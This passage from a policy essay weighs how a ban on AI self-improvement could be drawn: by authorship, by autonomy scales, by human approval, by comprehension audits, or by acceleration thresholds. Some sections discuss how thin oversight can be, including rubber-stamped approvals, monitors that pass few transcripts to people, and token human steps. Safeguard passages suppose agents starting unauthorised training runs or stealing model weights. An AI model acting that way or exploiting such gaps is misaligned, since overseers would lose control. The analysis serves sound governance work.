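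Patent law has a partial safeguard: an idea is not complete if turning it into a working invention takes extensive research. A researcher therefore could not type "make training more stable" and claim whatever the agents found. But R1-Zero's designers had a complete idea and described it precisely, and the machine's work was to carry it out. A court would also have to decide what counts as extensive research when agents can run a thousand experiments overnight.

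The test's effect would depend on the unit that officials examine. In patent law it is the claim, but a training run has no claims. If a regulator examined whole models, one good human idea could make everything the agents did around it permissible. If it examined every change, the test would slow a self-improvement loop considerably, since each improvement would have to wait for a person to think of it. It would also forbid an agent from repairing a crashed training job unless a person had worked out the repair first. At a company like Anthropic, the regulator would have to judge a very large number of small changes. The loop could still compound if each model helped researchers have ideas faster.

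### Who would supply the proof

The two Thaler cases are unusual because the applicant insisted that the machine had done the work, while most applicants have an interest in crediting a human. In 2024 the USPTO reminded applicants of their duty to disclose evidence that an AI had made a contribution credited to a named inventor, but added that they rarely needed to submit information about inventorship. The 2025 notice does not mention that duty, though the underlying regulation remains.

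Patent law tolerates this partly because accused infringers provide a second check. A company accused of infringing a patent can try to invalidate it by showing that the named inventor did not invent the thing, and it has a financial motive to do so. Nobody has the same motive to challenge the authorship of a training method that a laboratory keeps secret. The laboratory would hold the evidence, and under a ban it would lose far more than a patent by admitting that its agents had the idea.

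AI agents leave better evidence of authorship than human colleagues do, since a session log shows who proposed a change and when. A regulator could require laboratories to keep these logs and presume that an AI proposed a change unless the logs showed otherwise. A researcher could evade this rule by asking a model for ideas in a private chat and typing the best one into the official session as her own.

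## Can the line be set by degree of autonomy?

A rule based on autonomy would limit how much of the research AI systems may do between human decisions, regardless of who had the idea. A researcher can defeat an authorship test by passing off an AI's idea as her own, but her laboratory would find it harder to hide that its agents had worked for a month without a human decision. Drafters would need a scale for this, and the existing scales measure different things.

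### What the scales measure

Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,250 papers in their survey by who validates an improvement and by what the system improves. A human "in the loop" reviews each change, a human "on the loop" only audits outcomes and controls deployment, and a closed loop has no human in either role. The systems improve their behaviour in use (393 papers), their weights through training (340), the evaluator that determines what counts as better (318) or AI research itself (139).

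In nearly all the papers, a human is on the loop. Closed loops are rare. Chen and colleagues are most concerned about those in which the system also rewrites its own definition of "better", which are among the rarest. Their survey includes only what laboratories publish, so it probably misses the most advanced work.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) measures how much of the work AI does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides a frontier laboratory's work into more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. It rates each task from 0 to 5:

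- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but doesn't change how people work.
- 2: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction.
- 4: AI "leads". It completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
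- 5: AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI's staff assigned the ratings themselves and call them quite subjective.

Anthropic adopted this scale in September 2026 for its R&D Automation Index. It built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It used its own models to rate the work. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

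The effect of a ban would therefore depend heavily on the level it started from. In August, a ban on level 5 would have stopped nothing at Anthropic. A ban starting at level 4 would have stopped about a quarter of its AI research and development, and one starting at level 3 would have stopped almost all of it. Six months earlier, a ban starting at level 4 would have stopped less than 1 percent.

Small differences in wording can also change the level assigned. Epoch AI allows "little" human involvement at level 5. Mint describes Anthropic's level 5 as a system that identifies a problem, determines what work it needs, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement. If a person spent ten minutes on a month-long project, the project would probably count as level 5 under Epoch AI's wording and level 4 under Anthropic's.

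A five-level scale from China measures how far a system directs its own improvement. Researchers proposed it in September 2026 in a paper not yet peer-reviewed at the time, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* At the lower levels, people lead most of the development. At higher levels, the system identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves its own method of self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, attributes what appears to be the same scale to Duan and colleagues. It places its own system on the lowest three levels, although that system leaves the underlying model unchanged. A ban that started at level 3 could therefore cover a robot's skill library.

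In an October 2026 RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues introduce a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. They also identify figures that laboratories do not report systematically, including the share of work they have automated and the computing power they allocate to AI-directed experiments. Computing power may be the easier of the two to audit, because laboratories already have to schedule their chips, but someone would still have to decide when an experiment counts as AI-directed.

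### Where the scales disagree

A self-improvement loop can be nearly closed while people do much of the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines "operational closure" as the fraction of a potential gain in research productivity that survives the whole development process. Suppose a model's ideas could make research 10 percent faster. If people evaluate the ideas quickly and adopt the good ones, the next round might keep nine of those ten percentage points. If unsupervised agents produce the same ideas but most fail evaluation or never reach the next model, the next round might keep only two, which would make this loop less closed than the one with people in it.

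Chen and colleagues' categories and Epoch AI's levels also disagree about documented systems. The table applies both definitions to four of them.

| System | Who validates the improvement (Chen and colleagues) | How much of the work AI does (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini's training | Human on the loop: measured running times scored each rule, and researchers tested the result | Level 4 for finding the rule |
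| Anthropic's agents on weak supervision | Human on the loop: agents worked towards a score, and people wrote the rubric | Level 4 for the experiments, 0 or 1 for choosing the problem |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | Closed within the training run, human on the loop for the finished model | Low: people designed the training method |
| Kirgis and colleagues' paper-writing agents | No improvement loop: the papers did not feed into a later round | Level 4, close to 5 |

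R1-Zero and the paper-writing agents rank in opposite orders on the two scales. Nobody reviewed the thousands of updates in R1-Zero's training, but people had done the research behind it. The paper-writing agents worked almost alone for days but did not improve any AI system. A ban on closed loops might forbid R1-Zero's training run and allow the agents, while a ban starting at level 4 would forbid the agents and allow the training run.

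A drafter could reply that the updates inside a training run are too small to count as a loop. The rule would then need to define the size of a round, as a rule limiting training rounds would.

Developers do not use "closed" consistently either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who puts Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 4 "the loop is fully closed", but people still steer the agents by intent and step in when something unusual happens. Chen and colleagues would probably classify that as a human on the loop. Cherny's step 4 also has little in common with Epoch AI's level 4, so a law that used a number from one of these scales would have to name the scale.

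### Which link to cut

To close a loop, AI systems have to propose a change, run the experiment, judge the result and adopt the change. The loop is recursive only if the adopted change helps with the next round. Suppose agents are improving the filter that removes bad web pages from training data. They propose a new filter, train a small model on the pages it keeps, and compare that model's error with the error of one trained on the old filter's pages. They then use the better filter to prepare the training data for the next large model. If that model is better at designing filters, using it in the next round makes the loop recursive.

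A legal limit on AI systems running experiments would make little sense, because programs have run them unattended since grid search was introduced. A limit on AI systems proposing changes would amount to an authorship test, with the same problems of proof.

Drawing the line by who judges the results looks more promising. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of surveyed self-improvement systems verify their results against a machine-checkable target. It also argues, from a comparison of 22 domains, that self-improvement loops arise where results can be checked, whether or not models are already good at the work. A rule that people must judge every result would therefore stop most loops.

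That rule would also stop grid search, and it could make AI systems less reliable. Chen and colleagues describe how researchers found that models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and so added external checks such as running the code. Chen and colleagues call this change "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". If the law required human judgment instead of these checks, people would have to judge thousands of results that a program can judge better.

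A narrower rule could forbid AI systems from changing the criterion of success. It would cover the closed loops that most concern Chen and colleagues. It might also cover Constitutional AI, because the model's judgments train the preference model that scores later answers. It would not cover a system like AlphaEvolve, whose goal of making Gemini's kernel faster never needed to change.

Adoption is probably the best step to regulate. An adopted change enters a codebase, a data pipeline or a training run, which usually leaves a record. An inspector can check who authorised the change without working out who had the idea. Agents may also try a thousand filters and adopt only one, so people would have far fewer decisions to make than if they had to approve every trial.

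Agents can also adopt changes to their own instructions, tools and stored notes while they work, a kind of improvement that belongs to the largest category in Chen and colleagues' survey. If the rule covered only new models, it would miss these changes, and if it covered every saved note, agents could hardly function. A workable rule might require authorisation for changes to a frontier model's training and to the standing tools of the agents that work on it, though it would achieve little if people approved every change without reading it.

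A drafter could instead require a delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research, a proposal by Lifland and colleagues that Bodkin and colleagues mention. Enforcing the delay would not require measuring autonomy, but the developer would have to keep its researchers from using the new model in the meantime.

### Full closure or partial closure

A ban on fully closed loops would be the easiest version for developers to accept, because no laboratory has disclosed one. It would allow current tools but forbid the system that Good described. It would also directly address the loss of oversight, since by definition nobody reviews the changes in a closed loop.

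But AI development could accelerate substantially before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility.

METR's later work supports this criticism. It studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI assistance explained much of the change. It also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish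 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A ban on full closure would therefore have permitted all the work behind the doubling.

METR's estimate is uncertain because the gain may not extend to messier tasks that are hard to grade, Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, and METR's own team disagreed about some findings. But even if the true gain were much smaller, the ban would not have affected it.

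A ban on partial closure has to specify which degrees of closure it covers. If it covered every loop that a human supervises, it would forbid most of the work in Chen and colleagues' survey, including standard post-training. If it started at level 4, it would still cover routine work, such as an agent that watches training runs and restarts the ones that crash. A better version would let agents propose changes, run experiments and judge the results, but require a person to authorise any change that enters a frontier model's training. This would do more to protect oversight than to limit speed, since a laboratory could authorise good changes quickly and still double its pace.

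Any threshold between full and partial closure will also look arbitrary. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the Chinese paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

### What an autonomy rating can hide

Autonomy varies from task to task, so an average can hide a closed loop. Suppose a laboratory has 60 research tasks. Its agents work at level 5 on the four that make up kernel optimisation (proposing, testing, judging and adopting a new kernel) and at level 2 on the other 56, for an average of 2.2. In a second laboratory, agents work at level 3 on all 60 tasks, with people closely directing everything. Under a ban based on the average, the second laboratory would count as the more dangerous, although only the first has a loop that runs without people.

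Anthropic publishes the share of work at each level, which is better than an average because the four tasks would show up as work at level 5. The shares still would not show whether those tasks form a loop or are scattered across unrelated projects. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that any description of such a process must specify where people are involved as well as how much.

A developer could also add a token human step. Work moves from level 5 to level 4 if a person supervises it and approves the output, but level 4 does not require the person to understand it, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. At a large laboratory, this supervision could be minimal. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at a time in August, according to Mint. One of its automatic monitoring systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about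 50 of those reached a person. The monitors look for threats and do not judge research, but the figures give an idea of how little of the agents' activity people see.

Outsiders also have no good way to check the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. For example, a model that reads Slack messages might credit Claude with leading a project when a researcher had made the main decisions in a meeting that nobody wrote up. A ban would also give laboratories a reason to understate the AI's role in borderline work.

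Surveying staff might not give better figures. METR found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Outside evaluators could rate a sample of the records themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Everyone else would still have to trust what the evaluators were allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, and McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

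IFP, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for specific automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. A developer that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources to safer work. These thresholds would avoid the problem with averages, since each activity would have its own limit. But Epoch AI warns that a list based on how people now do research could miss progress that AI systems make in other ways. Bodkin and colleagues quote a similar doubt from a researcher in a survey on automated AI research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A law that named kernel optimisation and data filtering would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would not cover an agent that found another way to speed up training.

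## When does human approval count?

Several proposed bans would permit AI self-improvement that people have approved. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call for AI Red Lines explains what a person must do for the approval to count.

Suppose an agent designs a new filter for training data, and an engineer approves it after reading a one-paragraph summary. If she could not have recognised a bad filter from that summary, her approval did nothing to catch errors. If she also approved it in ten seconds, she barely slowed the research loop, and her approval only gave the laboratory someone to blame.

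### Approving without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

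Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with its classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. A researcher overseeing her own training run would probably do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as they handled more requests.

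Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, much more often than they reject single commands. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that what people are asked to approve affects how carefully they review it.

### Understanding as the standard

Clymer, Duan and colleagues discuss the Beijing red line in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025), which followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They say that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear" and do not supply any, but they recommend four safeguards, two of which bear directly on approval.

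Two safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. First, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and how they establish that those systems are safe. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Second, developers should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Any approval rule needs this detection because an agent could otherwise act without asking.

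The other two safeguards should be ready by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with relatively little computing power and a handful of human helpers. Developers should rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. They should also have security strong enough to stop spies, insiders and the AI systems from stealing critical software such as model weights.

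Clymer and colleagues say a laboratory has crossed the first threshold if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have crossed it. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. If that were right, giving up AI would cut output by three-quarters, while losing half the staff would cut it by roughly half. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but any gain clearly above twofold would meet the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the threshold a communication tool, not a trigger for action, so crossing it has no automatic consequences.

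A legal standard would have to specify how much understanding is enough. In the position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight is only nominal below a critical level of understanding. An overseer above that level can test an AI system's output for errors, rebuild the reasoning when something goes wrong, and recognise when the work should stop. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another.

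One argument is that people who receive finished answers stop practising the reasoning behind them. Nobody notices the loss while the answers are good, but when something unusual happens, the overseer can't work out which assumption failed. Oversight therefore fails suddenly after seeming to work for a long time. More accurate AI doesn't remove the problem, because rarer failures give people less practice and less warning.

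This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues do not measure the critical level or show that the failure is sudden. The evidence for a decline is better. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Even a steady decline would make approval less valuable.

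### Comprehension audits

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit, which tests whether approvers understand what they approve. It examines the people responsible for a piece of AI research, whereas most AI audits examine a model or a company's procedures. The unit of audit is a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a change to the training recipe or the addition of a dataset, and may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

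The auditors should preferably come from outside the company and spend months inside it, learning its systems as a new technical employee would. They choose contributions that are important or show signs that nobody reviewed them closely, and choose others at random. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

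The team must show thorough knowledge of the design, the software and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings. It doesn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. Each question needs only one team member who can answer it. For the data filter, auditors might ask which good pages it removes by mistake, what else the agent tried, and why the team trusted the comparison with the old filter. A team that could say only that the error went down would fail. The auditors grade what the team understood when it accepted the work, so studying for the audit afterward doesn't help.

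After a failure, the team must pause development of the contribution and stop releasing anything that depends on it, even internally, until it has closed the gap. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release and require it to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The rules forbid retaliation against individuals, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

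Auditing a sample is enough to find a widespread problem. If teams fail to understand a quarter of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5 percent, 17 audits have about a 58 percent chance, and reaching 99 percent takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting auditor setup. This is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

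Nobody has run one of these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature and that the few organisations qualified to do the work depend on the laboratories' voluntary cooperation. If a pilot found no gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the test was too weak. The audits also do not judge whether the science is good, so a team that thoroughly understands a bad idea would pass. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a safety brake, which seems right. They would limit research to the speed at which people can learn what their agents have done, though a team could weaken this limit by accepting larger and larger contributions and learning less about each.

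### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they enter the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026.

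Because developers started using AI in different months, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of events that affected everyone, but it can't rule out that people changed other habits in the month they adopted AI. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2. In their preferred estimate, the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI use.

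The number of pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Throughout, people approved about half of all pull requests without a written comment. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

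If thinner review were letting bad code through, engineers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, going from 91 to 85 percent. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are evidence against the worry about rubber-stamping. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have caught nothing, or the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes.

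He and colleagues caution that their measures miss outages, defects that surface slowly and code that becomes harder to maintain. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani quotes contrary figures from Faros AI, a software vendor, which found that incidents per pull request more than tripled among 22,000 developers as teams moved from low to high AI use. Faros sells tools to companies with this problem, so its figures deserve less weight than He and colleagues' study, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

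When a change to this company's products breaks customer software, customers complain and an engineer reverses it, but a fault in a frontier model's training data may show up only after the next model has finished training, if at all, and fixing it may mean training again. A flat reversal rate would therefore be much less reassuring to an AI developer.

### The arithmetic of review

Approval becomes nominal when reviewers don't have enough time to review each change carefully. If *R* people can each spend *h* hours a day on review, and a careful review takes *m* minutes, they can review at most 60 × *R* × *h* / *m* changes a day.

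If a careful review takes 30 minutes, a laboratory with 100 engineers who can each review for two hours a day can review at most 400 changes a day. If each engineer proposes one change a day, the 100 changes are well within that limit.

Now suppose output grows as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, where pull requests per developer doubled and their median length rose from 35 to 61 lines. If review time rises in proportion to length, a careful review takes 52 minutes and the limit drops to about 230 changes a day. The engineers now propose 200, so their approval can still be genuine, but they have little time to spare.

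Finally, suppose agents raise the total to 2,000 changes a day, or 20 per engineer. Each engineer's two hours of review would then allow six minutes per change, when a careful review takes 52. The laboratory would need almost nine times as many reviewers to approve every change with care. Reviewers will either skip most changes or skim all of them, and their signatures will look the same as those from careful reviews.

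The 30 minutes and the two hours are guesses, but doubling or halving them would only move the limit, not remove it. As models improve, they produce more changes for reviewers who have the same number of hours. AI can shorten each review, and a law should not discourage that. Anthropic looked back at past claude.ai incidents and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. But if Claude writes and reviews a change, and a person signs off after reading only Claude's verdict, the person has approved the verdict and knows little about the change.

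### A change, an experiment or a training run

The review workload depends on what the law requires people to approve. A rule requiring approval of each change is the easiest to write and check, because code repositories already record who approved what. But at 2,000 changes a day, people would mostly sign off without a real review. Lawmakers could require a minimum review time, but a reviewer could leave a change open for 52 minutes without reading it. An engineer woken at night to approve the repair of a crashed job is also unlikely to read the change closely.

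When people approve each experiment, they judge a plan, which they seem to examine more critically than single commands. If the 2,000 changes belong to 100 experiments, the engineers can also spend two hours on each experiment. However, a law would have to define an experiment. If an agent tries forty learning-rate schedules, that could count as one experiment or forty, and a laboratory short of reviewers will count it as one. People also approve the plan before the results exist, so they still have to trust the agent's account of what happened.

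Large training runs are few, expensive, and hard to hide from an inspector who can see how a company schedules its chips. Requiring approval for each run would therefore be much easier to enforce, and the wait could slow the loop. But a single run may incorporate thousands of changes, which nobody can review in one sitting. An executive who approves the run knows the test scores and the budget, but may know very little else.

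Comprehension audits fit this last rule well. Before a run starts, the developer could list its contributions and name the people who can explain each one, and auditors could question a random sample. A serious failure would delay the run. Agents could then make thousands of small changes without asking anyone, as long as the people who accepted the work understood it. The rule would still not cover improvements that need no large run, such as better tools for the agents. It would also depend on detecting unauthorised runs, which Clymer and colleagues recommend.

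## Can the line be set by the size of the gain?

Comprehension audits would slow AI research only indirectly. Lawmakers could also limit its speed directly by forbidding AI assistance that makes progress more than, for example, twice as fast. They would then not have to determine who had an idea, how long an agent worked alone or whether an approval was genuine. The leading developers already use acceleration thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when AI progress reaches a stated multiple of its normal pace. A ban could use one of these thresholds.

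### The thresholds developers have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has the most detailed threshold. AI can cross the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. This requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and that automated research or engineering plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.

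The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. An earlier version did not make clear whether Anthropic meant doubling the pace of progress or its researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the normal pace. In an illustrative example from Anthropic, a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year and trains three times as efficiently, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, the developer would gain about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic had estimated the normal increase at 35-fold a year, which made the doubled figure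 roughly 1,000-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for Critical it also requires safeguards during development. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it can produce a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. These levels may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

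Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for the historical rate.

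None of these thresholds is a permanent ban. OpenAI comes closest, because it says it will halt further development of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google recommends tighter security for the model's weights and requires a risk assessment before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and published risk reports. A ban based on these thresholds would attach penalties to figures that the companies chose as triggers for their own safeguards.

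### Pausing at twofold

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a research note for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes stopping much earlier. Davidson would have a laboratory pause development once AI had doubled its pace, unless the laboratory had strong protections in place, because he considers a threefold acceleration extremely dangerous.

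Davidson counts only software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and methods, not extra chips. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. At three times that pace, it would halve three times a year, so after one year the laboratory could do eight times as much with the same chips. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without more computing power, but starting from a far more capable system.

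He also points out that waiting for new chips, and for the money to buy them, now slows every laboratory, and that each can estimate its rivals' capabilities from the chips they own. Fast software progress would remove both checks. He thinks that progress might accelerate further soon after it had tripled, so he sets the pause at a doubling to leave some margin.

His trigger is met when a laboratory makes three years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2020–23, within 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. For the laboratory in the example, that means an eightfold cut in training requirements over 18 months. The long window makes it less likely that one lucky period will meet the trigger. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough. If the cause is unclear, the laboratory should pause at least temporarily while it finds out.

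Davidson calls the note rough, and he judged rather than derived that threefold is the dangerous point. His figures are still useful for comparing the companies' thresholds. In Anthropic's illustration, chips and software each contribute a threefold gain a year. If AI speeds up software but the supply of chips still only triples, software has to improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81, which is three years of software progress in one. On these numbers, Anthropic's doubling corresponds to the threefold software pace that Davidson fears, well past the point at which he would pause.

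OpenAI's fivefold figure is much further away. Five ordinary years of progress in one year would be about a 59,000-fold gain, and if chips still only tripled, software would have to improve at nine times its usual pace. The conversion is rough, because OpenAI counts generations of models and requires the pace to last only several months. Even so, it supports a critique published online. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the level is too permissive.

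### What would have happened without AI

All of these thresholds depend on comparing a laboratory's progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose a laboratory's training efficiency improved threefold last year and sixfold this year. This year its agents took over much of the coding, but it also hired 40 percent more researchers and doubled the computing power available for experiments, and one team had an unusually good idea. The laboratory can only estimate how much of the improvement came from the agents.

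These causes also interact. Agents that propose a thousand experiments are of little use without the chips to run them, and extra chips are less useful to a small team that has run out of experiments to try. If the gain needed both, an analyst could credit the whole gain to either one.

Progress might also have slowed without AI. Ideas get harder to find, and IFP considers it possible that even fully automated research would only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. Suppose the pace would have halved this year, but AI assistance kept it level. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic's threshold would still not be met, because it also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the best earlier period. That seems right for a rule about speed, since everyone outside the laboratory has as much time to prepare as before, but it makes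 the threshold a poor test of whether AI is improving AI.

A clean baseline is also getting harder to find. Davidson uses 2020–23 and OpenAI uses 2024. Anthropic looks for a period without significant AI contributions, but that period is further in the past every year, and companies then had fewer chips and staff and used different methods.

Anthropic and Davidson both deal with this uncertainty by requiring only that AI be a "plausible" cause of the acceleration. This is a sensible standard for taking precautions, because a false alarm wastes only some time and money. It would be a weak basis for a criminal case, where a prosecutor would have to prove that AI caused the acceleration and the company could argue that new hires did.

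### What trials of the tools show

A randomised trial creates the missing comparison and measures uplift, the gain that AI assistance causes compared with the same work done without it.

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers for 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where the tools were allowed. They had expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20 percent. The trial was small and the tools are now old, but the developers' mistake about their own speed matters more for a ban than the slowdown does, because a regulator that relied on staff surveys to measure acceleration could mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

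METR repeated the experiment with later tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do unaided, which were probably the ones where AI helped most. As the tools improve, it will get harder to find people willing to work without AI for comparison.

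Output can also be a misleading measure of the gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. A threshold based on coding activity would therefore overstate the gain in finished software.

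### From faster coding to faster research

Amdahl's law can be written as a formula for how much a faster part speeds up the whole. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* the factor by which it does so. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding is 30 percent of a laboratory's research work and AI makes 80 percent of that coding ten times faster. Then *p* is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and *s* is 10. The research now takes 0.76 + 0.024, or 0.784, of the original time, so it goes about 1.28 times faster overall. Even if AI did that part of the coding instantly, the overall speedup would be only 1.32 times. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a tenfold speedup on most of its coding while its research is still far from twice as fast.

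If AI speeds up the work it helps with tenfold, it would have to help with about 56 percent of all research work to double the overall pace, and about 74 percent to triple it. The second figure is close to Davidson's estimate that tripling the pace of software progress would probably require automating more than 75 percent of research tasks. The fourfold gain that the median respondent claimed in Anthropic's staff poll would need a tenfold speed-up across 83 percent of the work. Anthropic thought the true gain was lower, and by this formula it was probably right.

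The formula gives a plausible explanation for the gap between activity and releases in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30 percent, coding would be a little over a third of the work of producing a release.

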